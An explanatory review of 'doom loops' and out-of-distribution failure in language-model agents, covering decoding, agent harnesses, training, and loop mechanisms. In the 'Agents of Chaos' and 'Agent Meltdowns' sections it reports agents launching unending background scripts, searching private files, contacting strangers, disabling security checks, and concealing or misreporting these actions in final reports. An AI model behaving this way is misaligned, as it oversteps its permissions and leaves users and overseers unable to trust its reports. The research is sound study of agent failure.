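# Out-of-distribution failure in language-model agents and whether training can eliminate it

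## How language-model agents work and what a doom loop is

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly on one task. The model writes an action, such as a command or a web search. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next action. Agents write software, search the web and answer email, often with nobody watching. Sometimes an agent gets stuck repeating itself without making progress, which engineers call a doom loop. It may send the same search again and again, or write the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. A common explanation is that the agent has met a situation its training did not prepare it for. That would make the doom loop a form of out-of-distribution failure, which is failure on inputs unlike the training data.

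### Predicting and choosing the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Text Generation*, a set of university lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), reduces the procedure for producing longer text to three steps: starting with some initial text, choosing a next token according to the model's probabilities, and appending that token before returning to the second step. Each chosen token therefore becomes part of the input from which the model predicts all later tokens. This includes odd or mistaken tokens, because the procedure has no step for removing them.

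The simplest way to choose is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$. The more likely token's probability rises to 69% at $T = 0.5$ and 98% at $T = 0.1$. It approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero, and the limit is greedy decoding.

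Greedy decoding alone does not cause a loop, because the text grows with every token and the model never sees exactly the same input twice. To loop, the model must also continue the longer text just as it continued the shorter one. When that happens at temperature zero, the model cannot escape the loop, according to *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post by Liquid AI, a developer of small models. The post describes low temperatures as typical for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. However, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping.

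### The agent cycle

To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model. The harness runs the cycle, executes the tools and controls what text the model sees. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of the eleven, it takes about 100 lines of code and consists of a loop, one tool, a list of messages that only grows, and limits on cost and the number of steps.

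*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle normally ends when the model writes a final message, so a model that never writes one will continue until some limit in the harness stops it.

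An agent's context is the text available to the model at a given step. The context grows with every action, but each model has a context window, a limit on the total tokens in each call's input and output. When the context passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version in a step called compaction.

An agent's record of what it has already tried is mostly text in its context, and losing that text can make the agent repeat itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 compacted histories from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each prepared with and without the record of the agent's most recent tool call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

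### How developers train the model

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, divides training into three stages. In pretraining, the model picks up language, general knowledge and some reasoning by learning to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Mid-training adds knowledge of particular fields, such as code or medicine. Post-training then shapes behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a mathematics problem.

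Post-training takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on selected examples of the behaviour they want. Researchers also call this behaviour cloning when the examples are recordings of an expert's actions. In distillation, a student model learns to match the output of a stronger, usually larger, teacher model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score usually covers a whole attempt, so it doesn't show which step went wrong.

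Training is on-policy when the model being trained generates the sequences it learns from, and off-policy when they come from another source. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a novice will rarely reach the same positions. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. In on-policy distillation, which the company adopted from earlier research, the student model generates the text and a teacher model grades every token.

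If a teacher never gets stuck in a loop, such as writing the same paragraph four times, its recordings contain no examples of how to get out of one. A student trained only on those recordings is therefore in a situation its training did not cover when it starts to repeat itself.

### What counts as a doom loop

In a doom loop, an agent repeats the same text, idea or action without making progress and does not break out by itself. Published usage is looser. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centric model, applies the term to a model that repeats a span of text until it reaches its output limit. OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection*, a documentation page for developers, extends it to an agent that keeps making the same tool call. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reserves "doom looping" for a model that uses thousands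 of tokens restating one uncertain fact in different words without resolving it.

Progress and escape are hard to measure automatically, so researchers count repeats, using quite different rules. Pipis and colleagues classify a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. This rule can miss long loops. A model that repeats a 500-token argument word for word has to produce about 9,500 tokens before the twentieth appearance, so the response does not count if the output limit cuts it off after fifteen rounds. Liquid AI requires only that a passage repeat at least four times, over at least 60 characters. This rule catches short loops earlier, but it would still miss a page-long argument that a model repeats three times before the limit, and it would count a song with a refrain printed four times as a loop.

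Exact matching misses loops whose text changes slightly with each repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans". Because the number at the head of each line changed, no stretch of 30 tokens recurred. The researchers therefore added a rule to flag consecutive lines that match once the numbering is removed. In a hand check of 81 outputs, the combined detector found 82% of the loops, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

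Chen and colleagues count a tool call as a loop if the agent has already made the same call, with the same arguments, and received the same result. If an agent checks every minute whether a download has finished, the check that returns a new answer does not count as a loop. According to OpenRouter's documentation, a rule of this type misses loops in which the agent puts a new timestamp into every call, because no two calls are the same.

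Chen and colleagues' rule also overcounts, because a single repeat qualifies as a loop even if the agent recovers at once. On their main benchmark, Qwen3-8B looped by this measure in 29.0% of tasks even with its full history available. With compaction switched on, it failed 85% of the runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that did not, so about one looping run in seven still succeeded. The gap does not prove that loops cause failure, since long and difficult tasks could cause both. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, offers some support for this explanation. With GPT-5.5, 22% of runs looped on tasks of one to three steps, compared with 70% on tasks of eleven steps or more. Some of the repeats in that study were agents sensibly refetching results that compaction had deleted. Looping rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how loops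 were counted.

### Words, ideas, actions and conversations

Verbatim repetition is the easiest kind of loop to recognise. When asked for the episodes of a television series, a larger Gemma 4 model repeated a fragment about one episode until it reached the maximum length.

A model can keep repeating an idea in different words, which no exact-match rule will detect. Pipis and colleagues followed a small reasoning model through a competition problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. The model began sensibly, but then derived the same simple fact, that each word is a pair in alphabetical order, several times in different phrasings. Later it began repeating a single sentence. A counter of repeated strings would have detected the problem only at that point, well after progress had stopped. On another problem, the same model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made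 the same mistake again.

When an agent repeats actions, the loop involves the world outside the model. In one run that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It ran the search three times without marking anything, so it received the same coordinates each time.

A loop can also run between two agents, where each one's message is the other's prompt. The exchange can go on indefinitely even if neither agent repeats itself.

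A missing limit in the harness is a separate fault that is easy to confuse with a doom loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective bound, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. They left out cases where the agent only fails to make progress, because these do not show in the code. A doom loop stops when it reaches a firm step limit, whereas an unbounded cycle may never finish even if it does useful work at every turn.

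### Looping agents in *Agents of Chaos*

Both faults appeared in a live test from February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a handful of agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, memory files and access to a Discord chat server, and had twenty AI researchers probe them for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The looping case began with a false alarm, when two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly and their owner panicked and took one of them down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

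The researchers tried four times to produce a real loop, using two agents named Ash and Flux, both running the model Kimi K2.5. First they asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. Next they set a task in which each check changed the file being watched. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third attempt, the two agents discussed their projects, and Flux mistook its own earlier messages for messages from a second copy of itself. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

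The fourth attempt worked. The researchers instructed each agent to reply to each of the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job, again with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

This was probably not a doom loop in the strict sense. The agents were following an instruction to reply to every message, and it set no end point. Their conversation also progressed, and in the course of it they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. A guard against repeated actions would not have caught it, because the messages were all different. The guard described in OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, now on by default, ends a turn at the twentieth identical tool call in a row. The background scripts involved no model once started. They were ordinary programs with no exit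 condition, much closer to what Hou and colleagues looked for.

The clearest case of repetition occurred during setup, and Shapira and colleagues describe it in a later web version. An agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, until the researchers restricted it to unread mail. They attributed this to the lack of a stopping condition. The study was not designed to estimate how often any of these failures happen, and its setup went against OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people access to an agent. The study is good evidence that agents accept tasks with no defined end and don't set one themselves, but it is weaker evidence about how agents behave in situations their training didn't cover.

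### Defect or consequence of the design

Doom loops may be a fault of particular models that better training can remove. Liquid AI cut the rate in an early version of one of its models from 10.2% to 1.4% with a short course of extra training. Alternatively, doom loops may follow from the design, in which a model learns from a finite set of examples and then has to continue text that it wrote itself. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that, however large a model is, some problems may always be hard enough to make it loop. These views are partly compatible, because training could make doom loops rare on a set of test prompts without ruling them out on inputs that nobody has tried.

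## What counts as outside the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the probability distribution over inputs and continuations that its training examples were drawn from. An input is out of distribution if it is very unlikely or impossible under that distribution. An input can be absent from the training data and still be in distribution. For example, a sentence about the weather in Leeds that nobody has written before is in distribution for a model trained on English news, because the training data contains many similar sentences.

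Researchers also measure the distance between whole distributions. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use the total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$ assign to the same event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

If 1% of tool calls fail in the training data and 30% fail in use, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.29. Each failed call may still look exactly like one from training, so a large distance doesn't mean that any single input is unusual.

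### Three situations with one name

People use "out of distribution" for at least three situations. In one, the agent encounters something unfamiliar from outside, such as a tool released last week or a rule that applies in only one company. The input can also look the same while its meaning has changed, as when a negative word becomes slang for something good. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this as concept drift.

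A model's own mistakes can also take it outside the training distribution. During ordinary next-token training, the text before each token comes from the data and is normally correct, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, the preceding text includes the model's own mistakes. An agent that has deleted the wrong file and then misread the error message may be in a situation that no expert recording contains, even if the user's request was routine.

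A model can also fail on a familiar kind of input because it never learned the right continuation well, which strictly speaking is not an out-of-distribution failure. The small Gemma model that got stuck on "Volans" is an example, since lists of constellations are common on the web.

The remedies differ. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound that helps to show why. They consider a task of $T$ steps with $k$ tokens per step, and a model that has seen $n$ training examples of each step. With the constants simplified, the bound is

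$$\text{final error} \le C k \left( \sum_{i=1}^{T} \varepsilon_i + c\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}} + 2\sum_{i=1}^{T} d_i \right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the error on step $i$ under the best available setting of the model's parameters, and $d_i$ measures the mismatch between training and test data at that step. More data of the same sort increases $n$, which shrinks only the middle term, so it helps when the model has learned a step poorly from too few examples. It doesn't help when even the best parameters produce errors on the step, or when the test data contain something new. If the test data include an unfamiliar tool, the training data need examples of that tool or of many different tools.

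The bound has no term for contexts that already contain the model's own mistakes. The proof counts first mistakes, which by definition happen while the context is still correct, and assumes the worst case after that. Liang and colleagues note that the bound gives no guarantee about drift in the model's own output. More correct examples can make the first mistake rarer, but to teach recovery, the training data must include mistakes and what to do after them.

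### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can decide what falls outside its training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with machine-written stories that should contain no typos. The researchers then put a typo into a chosen share of the words to control how far the text is from the training data. The paper acknowledges that a true out-of-distribution dataset is hard to define for a model with massive pretraining. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, the largest models train on almost all the available data on the internet. Outsiders usually can't inspect that data, so they rely on indirect tests, which give conflicting results.

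The most literal test flags an input if its probability is low. Almost any long text would fail, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 50% per token, a 40-token tool call has a probability of about one in a trillion. Comparing texts of equal length fixes this, but some models assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their own training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) discuss such models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their explanation is that the most probable outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences nearly always contain about 600 heads, so a sequence with unusually high probability is also suspicious.

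A better model of the training data would not settle which inputs count as out of distribution. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that probability densities depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. That argument concerns continuous data such as images and doesn't carry over directly to tokens. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more general problem that an input's probability under the training distribution doesn't show whether the input is more probable under some other distribution.

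A different test is whether training contained anything similar, which depends on how similarity is measured. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the training images in the network's internal features. The detector scored 0.537 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. Larger models and more data reduced such errors only slowly. The model's confidence was no better a guide. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of that data as familiar also accepted over 90% of examples from two other datasets.

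An input also counts as outside the training distribution if it combines familiar parts in a new way. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit numbers times three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by three-digit numbers, it was right 2% of the time.

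Applied to three inputs that an agent might meet, the tests give different verdicts:

| Input | Low probability? | Nothing similar in training? | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new competition mathematics problem | No, the wording is normal for its kind | No, many similar problems exist | Usually, since it arranges known techniques in a new way |
| A tool argument renamed from "city" to "loc_ref" | Only at the new name | No, many tools take a place as input | Yes, a familiar function has a new name |
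| A transcript of 200 identical failed calls | No, each call is predictable from the one before | Yes for expert recordings, perhaps not for web text | Partly, since the parts are familiar but the length isn't |

By two of the three tests, the mathematics problem is an ordinary input. If the model fails on it, weak learning describes the failure at least as well as unfamiliarity does.

Names affect performance, so a renamed argument may matter even though the model only has to copy the new name from the tool's description. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) improved small models' results by renaming tools with words more familiar from pretraining, for example changing "Figlet" to "ascii_converter". *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that hiding the names in computer code lowered accuracy, and attributed part of the loss to names acting as cues for memorised answers. Memory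 can't be the whole explanation, because *ALIAS* (2026), which tested models on formal descriptions of software systems, found that renaming also lowered a Qwen model's score by 4.9 percentage points on tasks it had never seen.

Changing what an argument means is harder to deal with than changing its name. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) rewrote the argument formats of tools for 400 queries, for example by replacing Celsius with Fahrenheit. Getting the model to attend to the current tool description reduced calls with a missing argument or an invalid structure by about 9 percentage points and wrong argument names by about 6, but it reduced wrong values by less than 1 point. The models could pick up the new format from the context but still made mistakes converting the values.

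The transcript of failed calls is the clearest case of an input that is unusual because it is too predictable. If the model gives each token of a repeated 40-token call a probability of 99%, the whole call has a probability of 67%, compared with one in a trillion for the new call above. Human prose repeats itself far less. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its length and got 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens. Two hundred copies of a 40-token call would have a ratio of at most 0.005. Web text includes server logs that repeat one error for pages, so a model may have seen something similar, but those logs probably didn't show an agent noticing the problem and trying something else.

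### A controlled test of distance

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by creating their own. Their models worked on short strings of letters with two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer. The researchers trained models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They then moved the test problems away from the training problems in stages and counted the responses that were correct in every step:

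| Test problems | Trained from scratch | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pair, both operations seen in training | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation never seen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither operation seen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a new pair called for the alphabet operation twice, the model wrote the correct intermediate string but then finished as if the second operation were the shift, as in the closest training example. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right on strings of two, three, five or six letters. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, Llama and Qwen scored 0% on problems with only one. Random changes to the query at a noise level of 5% cut Llama's accuracy from 100% to 32% and Qwen's to 10%.

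Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem in which the upper bound on test error rises with the total variation distance. The theorem doesn't predict these results, so their case rests on the experiments. Test error need not rise when the bound does, and once the distance reaches one half, the bound is at least as high as the largest possible error.

The bottom two rows of the table are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model that has never seen an operation cannot know what its symbol means, and neither could a person. Only the second row tests something the model could have worked out. There, the training data contained three of the four possible pairs, but a model can fit three pairs perfectly by memorising each as a unit. The models quickly learned the missing kind of data when it made up only about 0.015% of further training.

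In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The results for Llama and Qwen partly answer this. His stronger objection is that applying fixed operations to letters is computation, which gives a model no occasion to notice a wrong turn and try another approach, as reasoning models do in natural language. The zero scores on one-operation problems also suggest that fine-tuning had taught the larger models to apply a two-step template regardless of the problem, so these scores are poor evidence of what those models could do before fine-tuning.

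More varied training changes the outcome. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chains drawn from five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates, and had it write out the current sequence and the remaining operations at every step. After training only on three-step chains, it solved 99% of three-step problems, 96% with five steps, 89% with seven and 79% with nine. Without the written steps, it solved 5% of nine-step problems. In another experiment, they kept one operation out of the longer training chains, so the model saw it only in single-step examples. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

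*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that step-by-step training data restored generalisation to new combinations. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models trained on problems of at most four steps also solved longer ones. Models can therefore learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, though much depends on whether the training data encouraged the model to learn the parts separately. Accuracy still fell as the chains of steps grew longer, and long agent tasks have far more than nine steps.

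### Unfamiliar situations without loops

None of these experiments counted loops. Agents that run into trouble often do something other than repeat themselves, which suggests that unfamiliar input alone isn't enough to cause a loop. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, May 2026) gave agents simple tasks and then put an ordinary obstacle in the way. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error in the environment, with no attacker involved.

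The study used seven errors: a missing file, a missing software package, a denied permission, a protected file, a web page that no longer exists, a page that loads only in part, and a website that refuses further requests. The agents combined eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with four harnesses, and ran in isolated environments. Comparison runs used the same tasks without the error. The researchers listed 13 meltdown behaviours, including searching private files, contacting strangers, switching off security checks and making false claims in the final report. A language model labelled the runs, and in a check its behaviour labels matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time.

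Of the 208 combinations of model, harness and behaviour, 164 (79%) showed meltdown behaviour of medium or high severity. A combination counts even if the behaviour is rare, so this figure measures how widespread the behaviours were. Of the 1,920 runs with an error, 1,244 (65%) showed meltdown behaviour. The agents disclosed only about half of these behaviours to the user.

Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were longer than other runs with errors. Agents often spent the extra steps searching more and more widely. In one run, a website blocked the download of a data file. The agent guessed at other addresses, tried the Internet Archive and a third-party proxy, found the site owner's résumé, emailed the owner to ask for the file, and was still searching the owner's code repositories when time ran out. It made no more progress than an agent stuck in a loop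 would have, but a detector that counts identical calls could easily have missed the failure.

Jha and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar these situations were to the models. Models have surely read about many missing web pages, but tasks that can't be completed may be unfamiliar to them because, as the researchers point out, many agent benchmarks assume that every task can be completed. The study is therefore strong evidence that blocked agents often fail without looping, but weaker evidence that they fail because they are out of distribution. Most of the runs used a single model, GPT-5, and each run included only one kind of error.

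Ivgi and colleagues tested unfamiliarity more directly by asking models for facts about people who don't exist, such as the titles of 25 manga by an invented artist. They used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. None of the models declined to answer. Models with fewer than a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and made up about 15% of their answers. Larger models repeated themselves less and made up more than 30%.

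### Loops on familiar input

Loops also start from ordinary requests. Reasoning models loop on competition mathematics, which is a standard part of their training. Ivgi and colleagues found repetition on 95 questions about facts that appear very often on the web, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The models typically gave correct answers, then invented some, then began to repeat. The prompt encouraged this by asking for 25 answers, more than exist. Without that number in the prompt, smaller Pythia models still averaged 16.4 repeated answers and larger ones averaged 9.7.

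These were mostly base models from 2024 or earlier, using greedy decoding, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The order of events is more informative. Each question was familiar, and the model began to fail when it ran out of things it knew. By the time it was repeating itself, its context contained a string of its own fabrications and repetitions, which made it a much stranger text than the original question.

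## How a loop begins

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain loops if models also loop on familiar questions. Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in learning, meaning gaps between the probabilities in the training data and those the model learns. Under greedy decoding, even a small gap can change which option the model picks.

### Which models loop, and on what

The researchers gave open reasoning models the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. They collected 20 responses for each problem, model and temperature, and let each response run to 30,000 tokens. These are some of the looping rates at temperature zero:

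| Model | Training | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Larger models looped less within each family, and the OpenThinker3 students looped more than their teacher. Size could explain much of the gap between the 1.5-billion-parameter student and its teacher, which is about 20 times larger. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of responses and QwQ-32B, which is the same size, in 4%, so that difference must come from training. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between these two models on puzzles and long calculations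 at temperature 0.6, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B repeated whole sentences in 36% of responses and QwQ-32B in 6%.

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, but their comparison mixes families trained in different ways. Among their R1-Distill-Qwen models, the total looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) examines only failed attempts on the 2025 AIME. With greedy decoding, 83% of the failures of a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained a loop, compared with 52% at 7 billion and 44% at 14 billion. Fewer failures therefore don't fully explain why larger models loop less.

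Most of the model families that Pipis and colleagues tested also looped more on harder problems. For each model, they picked the five problems it solved most often at temperature 0.8 and the five it solved least often, then compared looping at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated a sentence about producing it in plain text. They reached that point more often when the problem was easy, so difficulty with the mathematics can't explain those loops.

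### A hard step beside an easy one

Suppose at some point in a solution, the training data continue with a useful step 70% of the time and restate the problem 30% of the time. The useful step differs from problem to problem, while restating is always available. A model that had learned to recognise the useful step would give it a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would always choose it. Proposition 3.1 of the paper covers the case where the model can't identify which of several steps is useful.

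The proposition assumes $n$ kinds of context, all equally common in training. In a context of kind $i$, the data continue with a hard action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$, and with an easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. The model can't tell the kinds apart, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \ldots, q_n$ in all of them. Next-token training then minimises the average loss

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

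while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. At the minimum, each probability is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. Those weights already add up to 1, so

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The model has correctly learned how often the easy action occurs and how often one of the hard actions occurs. Its only error is to divide the hard actions' share equally among all $n$ of them. If the easy action has probability $p = 0.3$, the right action gets 0.70 when $n = 1$, 0.35 when $n = 2$ and 0.23 when $n = 3$. The easy action stays at 0.30, so greedy decoding switches to it at $n = 3$. If the easy action leads back to the same choice, the model may choose it again and begin a loop.

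In general, greedy decoding switches to restating the problem when $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. If the training data restated the problem only 5% of the time, the model would have to confuse 20 hard actions before greedy decoding selected restating. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because these probabilities are already the best possible for a model that can't tell the contexts apart. Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion, although the model doesn't weigh risks.

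The result is less exact for real text, where a step takes many tokens. Pipis and colleagues point out that training on tokens also raises the probability of whole steps, but greedy decoding compares single tokens. If three possible useful steps all begin with "Consider", that word has the full 0.70 probability, so greedy decoding picks it over the restatement, at least for that one word. The proposition also covers only a single choice. A transformer's context includes its earlier visits to the same point, so in principle it could choose differently the next time.

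### The star-graph experiment

Pipis and colleagues tested whether transformers get stuck this way by adapting a task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The task uses a star graph, where several separate paths lead out from a central node called the root. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and a goal at the end of one path, and must write the route from the root to the goal. The simplest method is to start at the goal and trace the route backwards.

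Next-token training makes that method hard to learn. During training, the model has the correct route so far whenever it predicts the next node, so it can get almost every node right by looking up which connection leaves the current node, without using the goal. This shortcut fails only at the root, where several paths begin, and that single step gives the model too little signal to learn the backward method. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited training data would not prevent this. A later paper, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), found accuracy no better than chance, because the trained models picked a path at random and then followed it correctly.

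Pipis and colleagues placed a start node before the root and replaced the direct routes in the training data with random walks. At each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump is easy to learn, because the model only has to copy the start node's label from the prompt. If the model can't distinguish between five paths, the proposition implies a probability of 0.14 for each path and 0.30 for the jump.

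The researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million such sequences and tested it on new graphs. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. It often went from the start to the root and back again until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers shortened the paths, the model learned to favour the correct path, stopped looping and solved nearly every graph.

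The loops returned in smaller models. On short paths with a larger set of node labels, a 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model returned from the root to the start about 10 times per graph and a one-layer model about 53 times. The smaller models also overestimated the probability of the jump. Averaged over their own walks, the two-layer model gave it a probability of 0.36 and the one-layer model 0.53, instead of 0.30. The proposition doesn't predict this, since it leaves the probability of the easy action at exactly $p$. Pipis and colleagues suggest that networks overestimate the probability of simple, common actions, but they have not tested this explanation.

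In this experiment, the test graphs came from the same distribution as the training graphs, so the loops began on in-distribution input. The loops then made the context out-of-distribution. A training walk jumps back from the root ten times in a row with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, so by the tenth return the context contains a history that hardly ever appeared in training.

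### Errors that persist between attempts

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walk chooses one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it hasn't found the goal. The model only has to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2, but it missed by a few hundredths, for example giving one path 0.25 and another 0.15.

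These errors persisted between visits to the root. On consecutive visits, the model's first choice stayed the same 80% of the time, whereas independent errors would give about 20%. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same one or two paths. The model visited its most-used path 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. If the errors had changed randomly between visits, greedy decoding would have picked a more or less random path each time and soon found the goal.

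The model's second choice of path also stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model's preferences can't persist only because its context shows which path it just took. Pipis and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to make errors that are correlated over time. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited paths removed these loops, so the tendency isn't fixed.

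A loop can begin when persistent errors combine with a hard step. In a test with ten paths, the researchers had the training walk choose the right path with probability 0.5, each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125, and the other five never. Suppose the model can't recognise the right path but can see in its context that it has already tried one of those four. Its best estimate for that path is 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is split evenly among the nine paths it can't tell apart, or about 0.097 each. The path that already failed is therefore the most probable choice, and greedy decoding takes it again. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping and 15% accuracy they observed.

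### A loop in a competition problem

One of the paper's two detailed examples from a real model shows both patterns. The task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B, with greedy decoding, begins by correctly deriving that the last digit must be even and that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18.

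The model then sets the last digit aside, calls it E, and considers the other seven. Because E occupies an even position, the other three even positions should add up to 18 − E, but the model writes that they add up to 18. This implies that E is zero, which isn't one of the available digits, so the model writes that it has reached a contradiction. About five more times, it goes back to the divisibility rule, derives the 18 again, and makes the same mistake, reaching the same contradiction.

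The model gets out by making a different mistake, which leads it to count the possibilities for each value of E. When E is 2, it needs sets of three remaining digits that add up to 17. It finds all three: 8, 6 and 3; 8, 5 and 4; and 7, 6 and 4. It then only needs to record the count and move on to the next value of E, but it rechecks the last set in the same words until it runs out of tokens.

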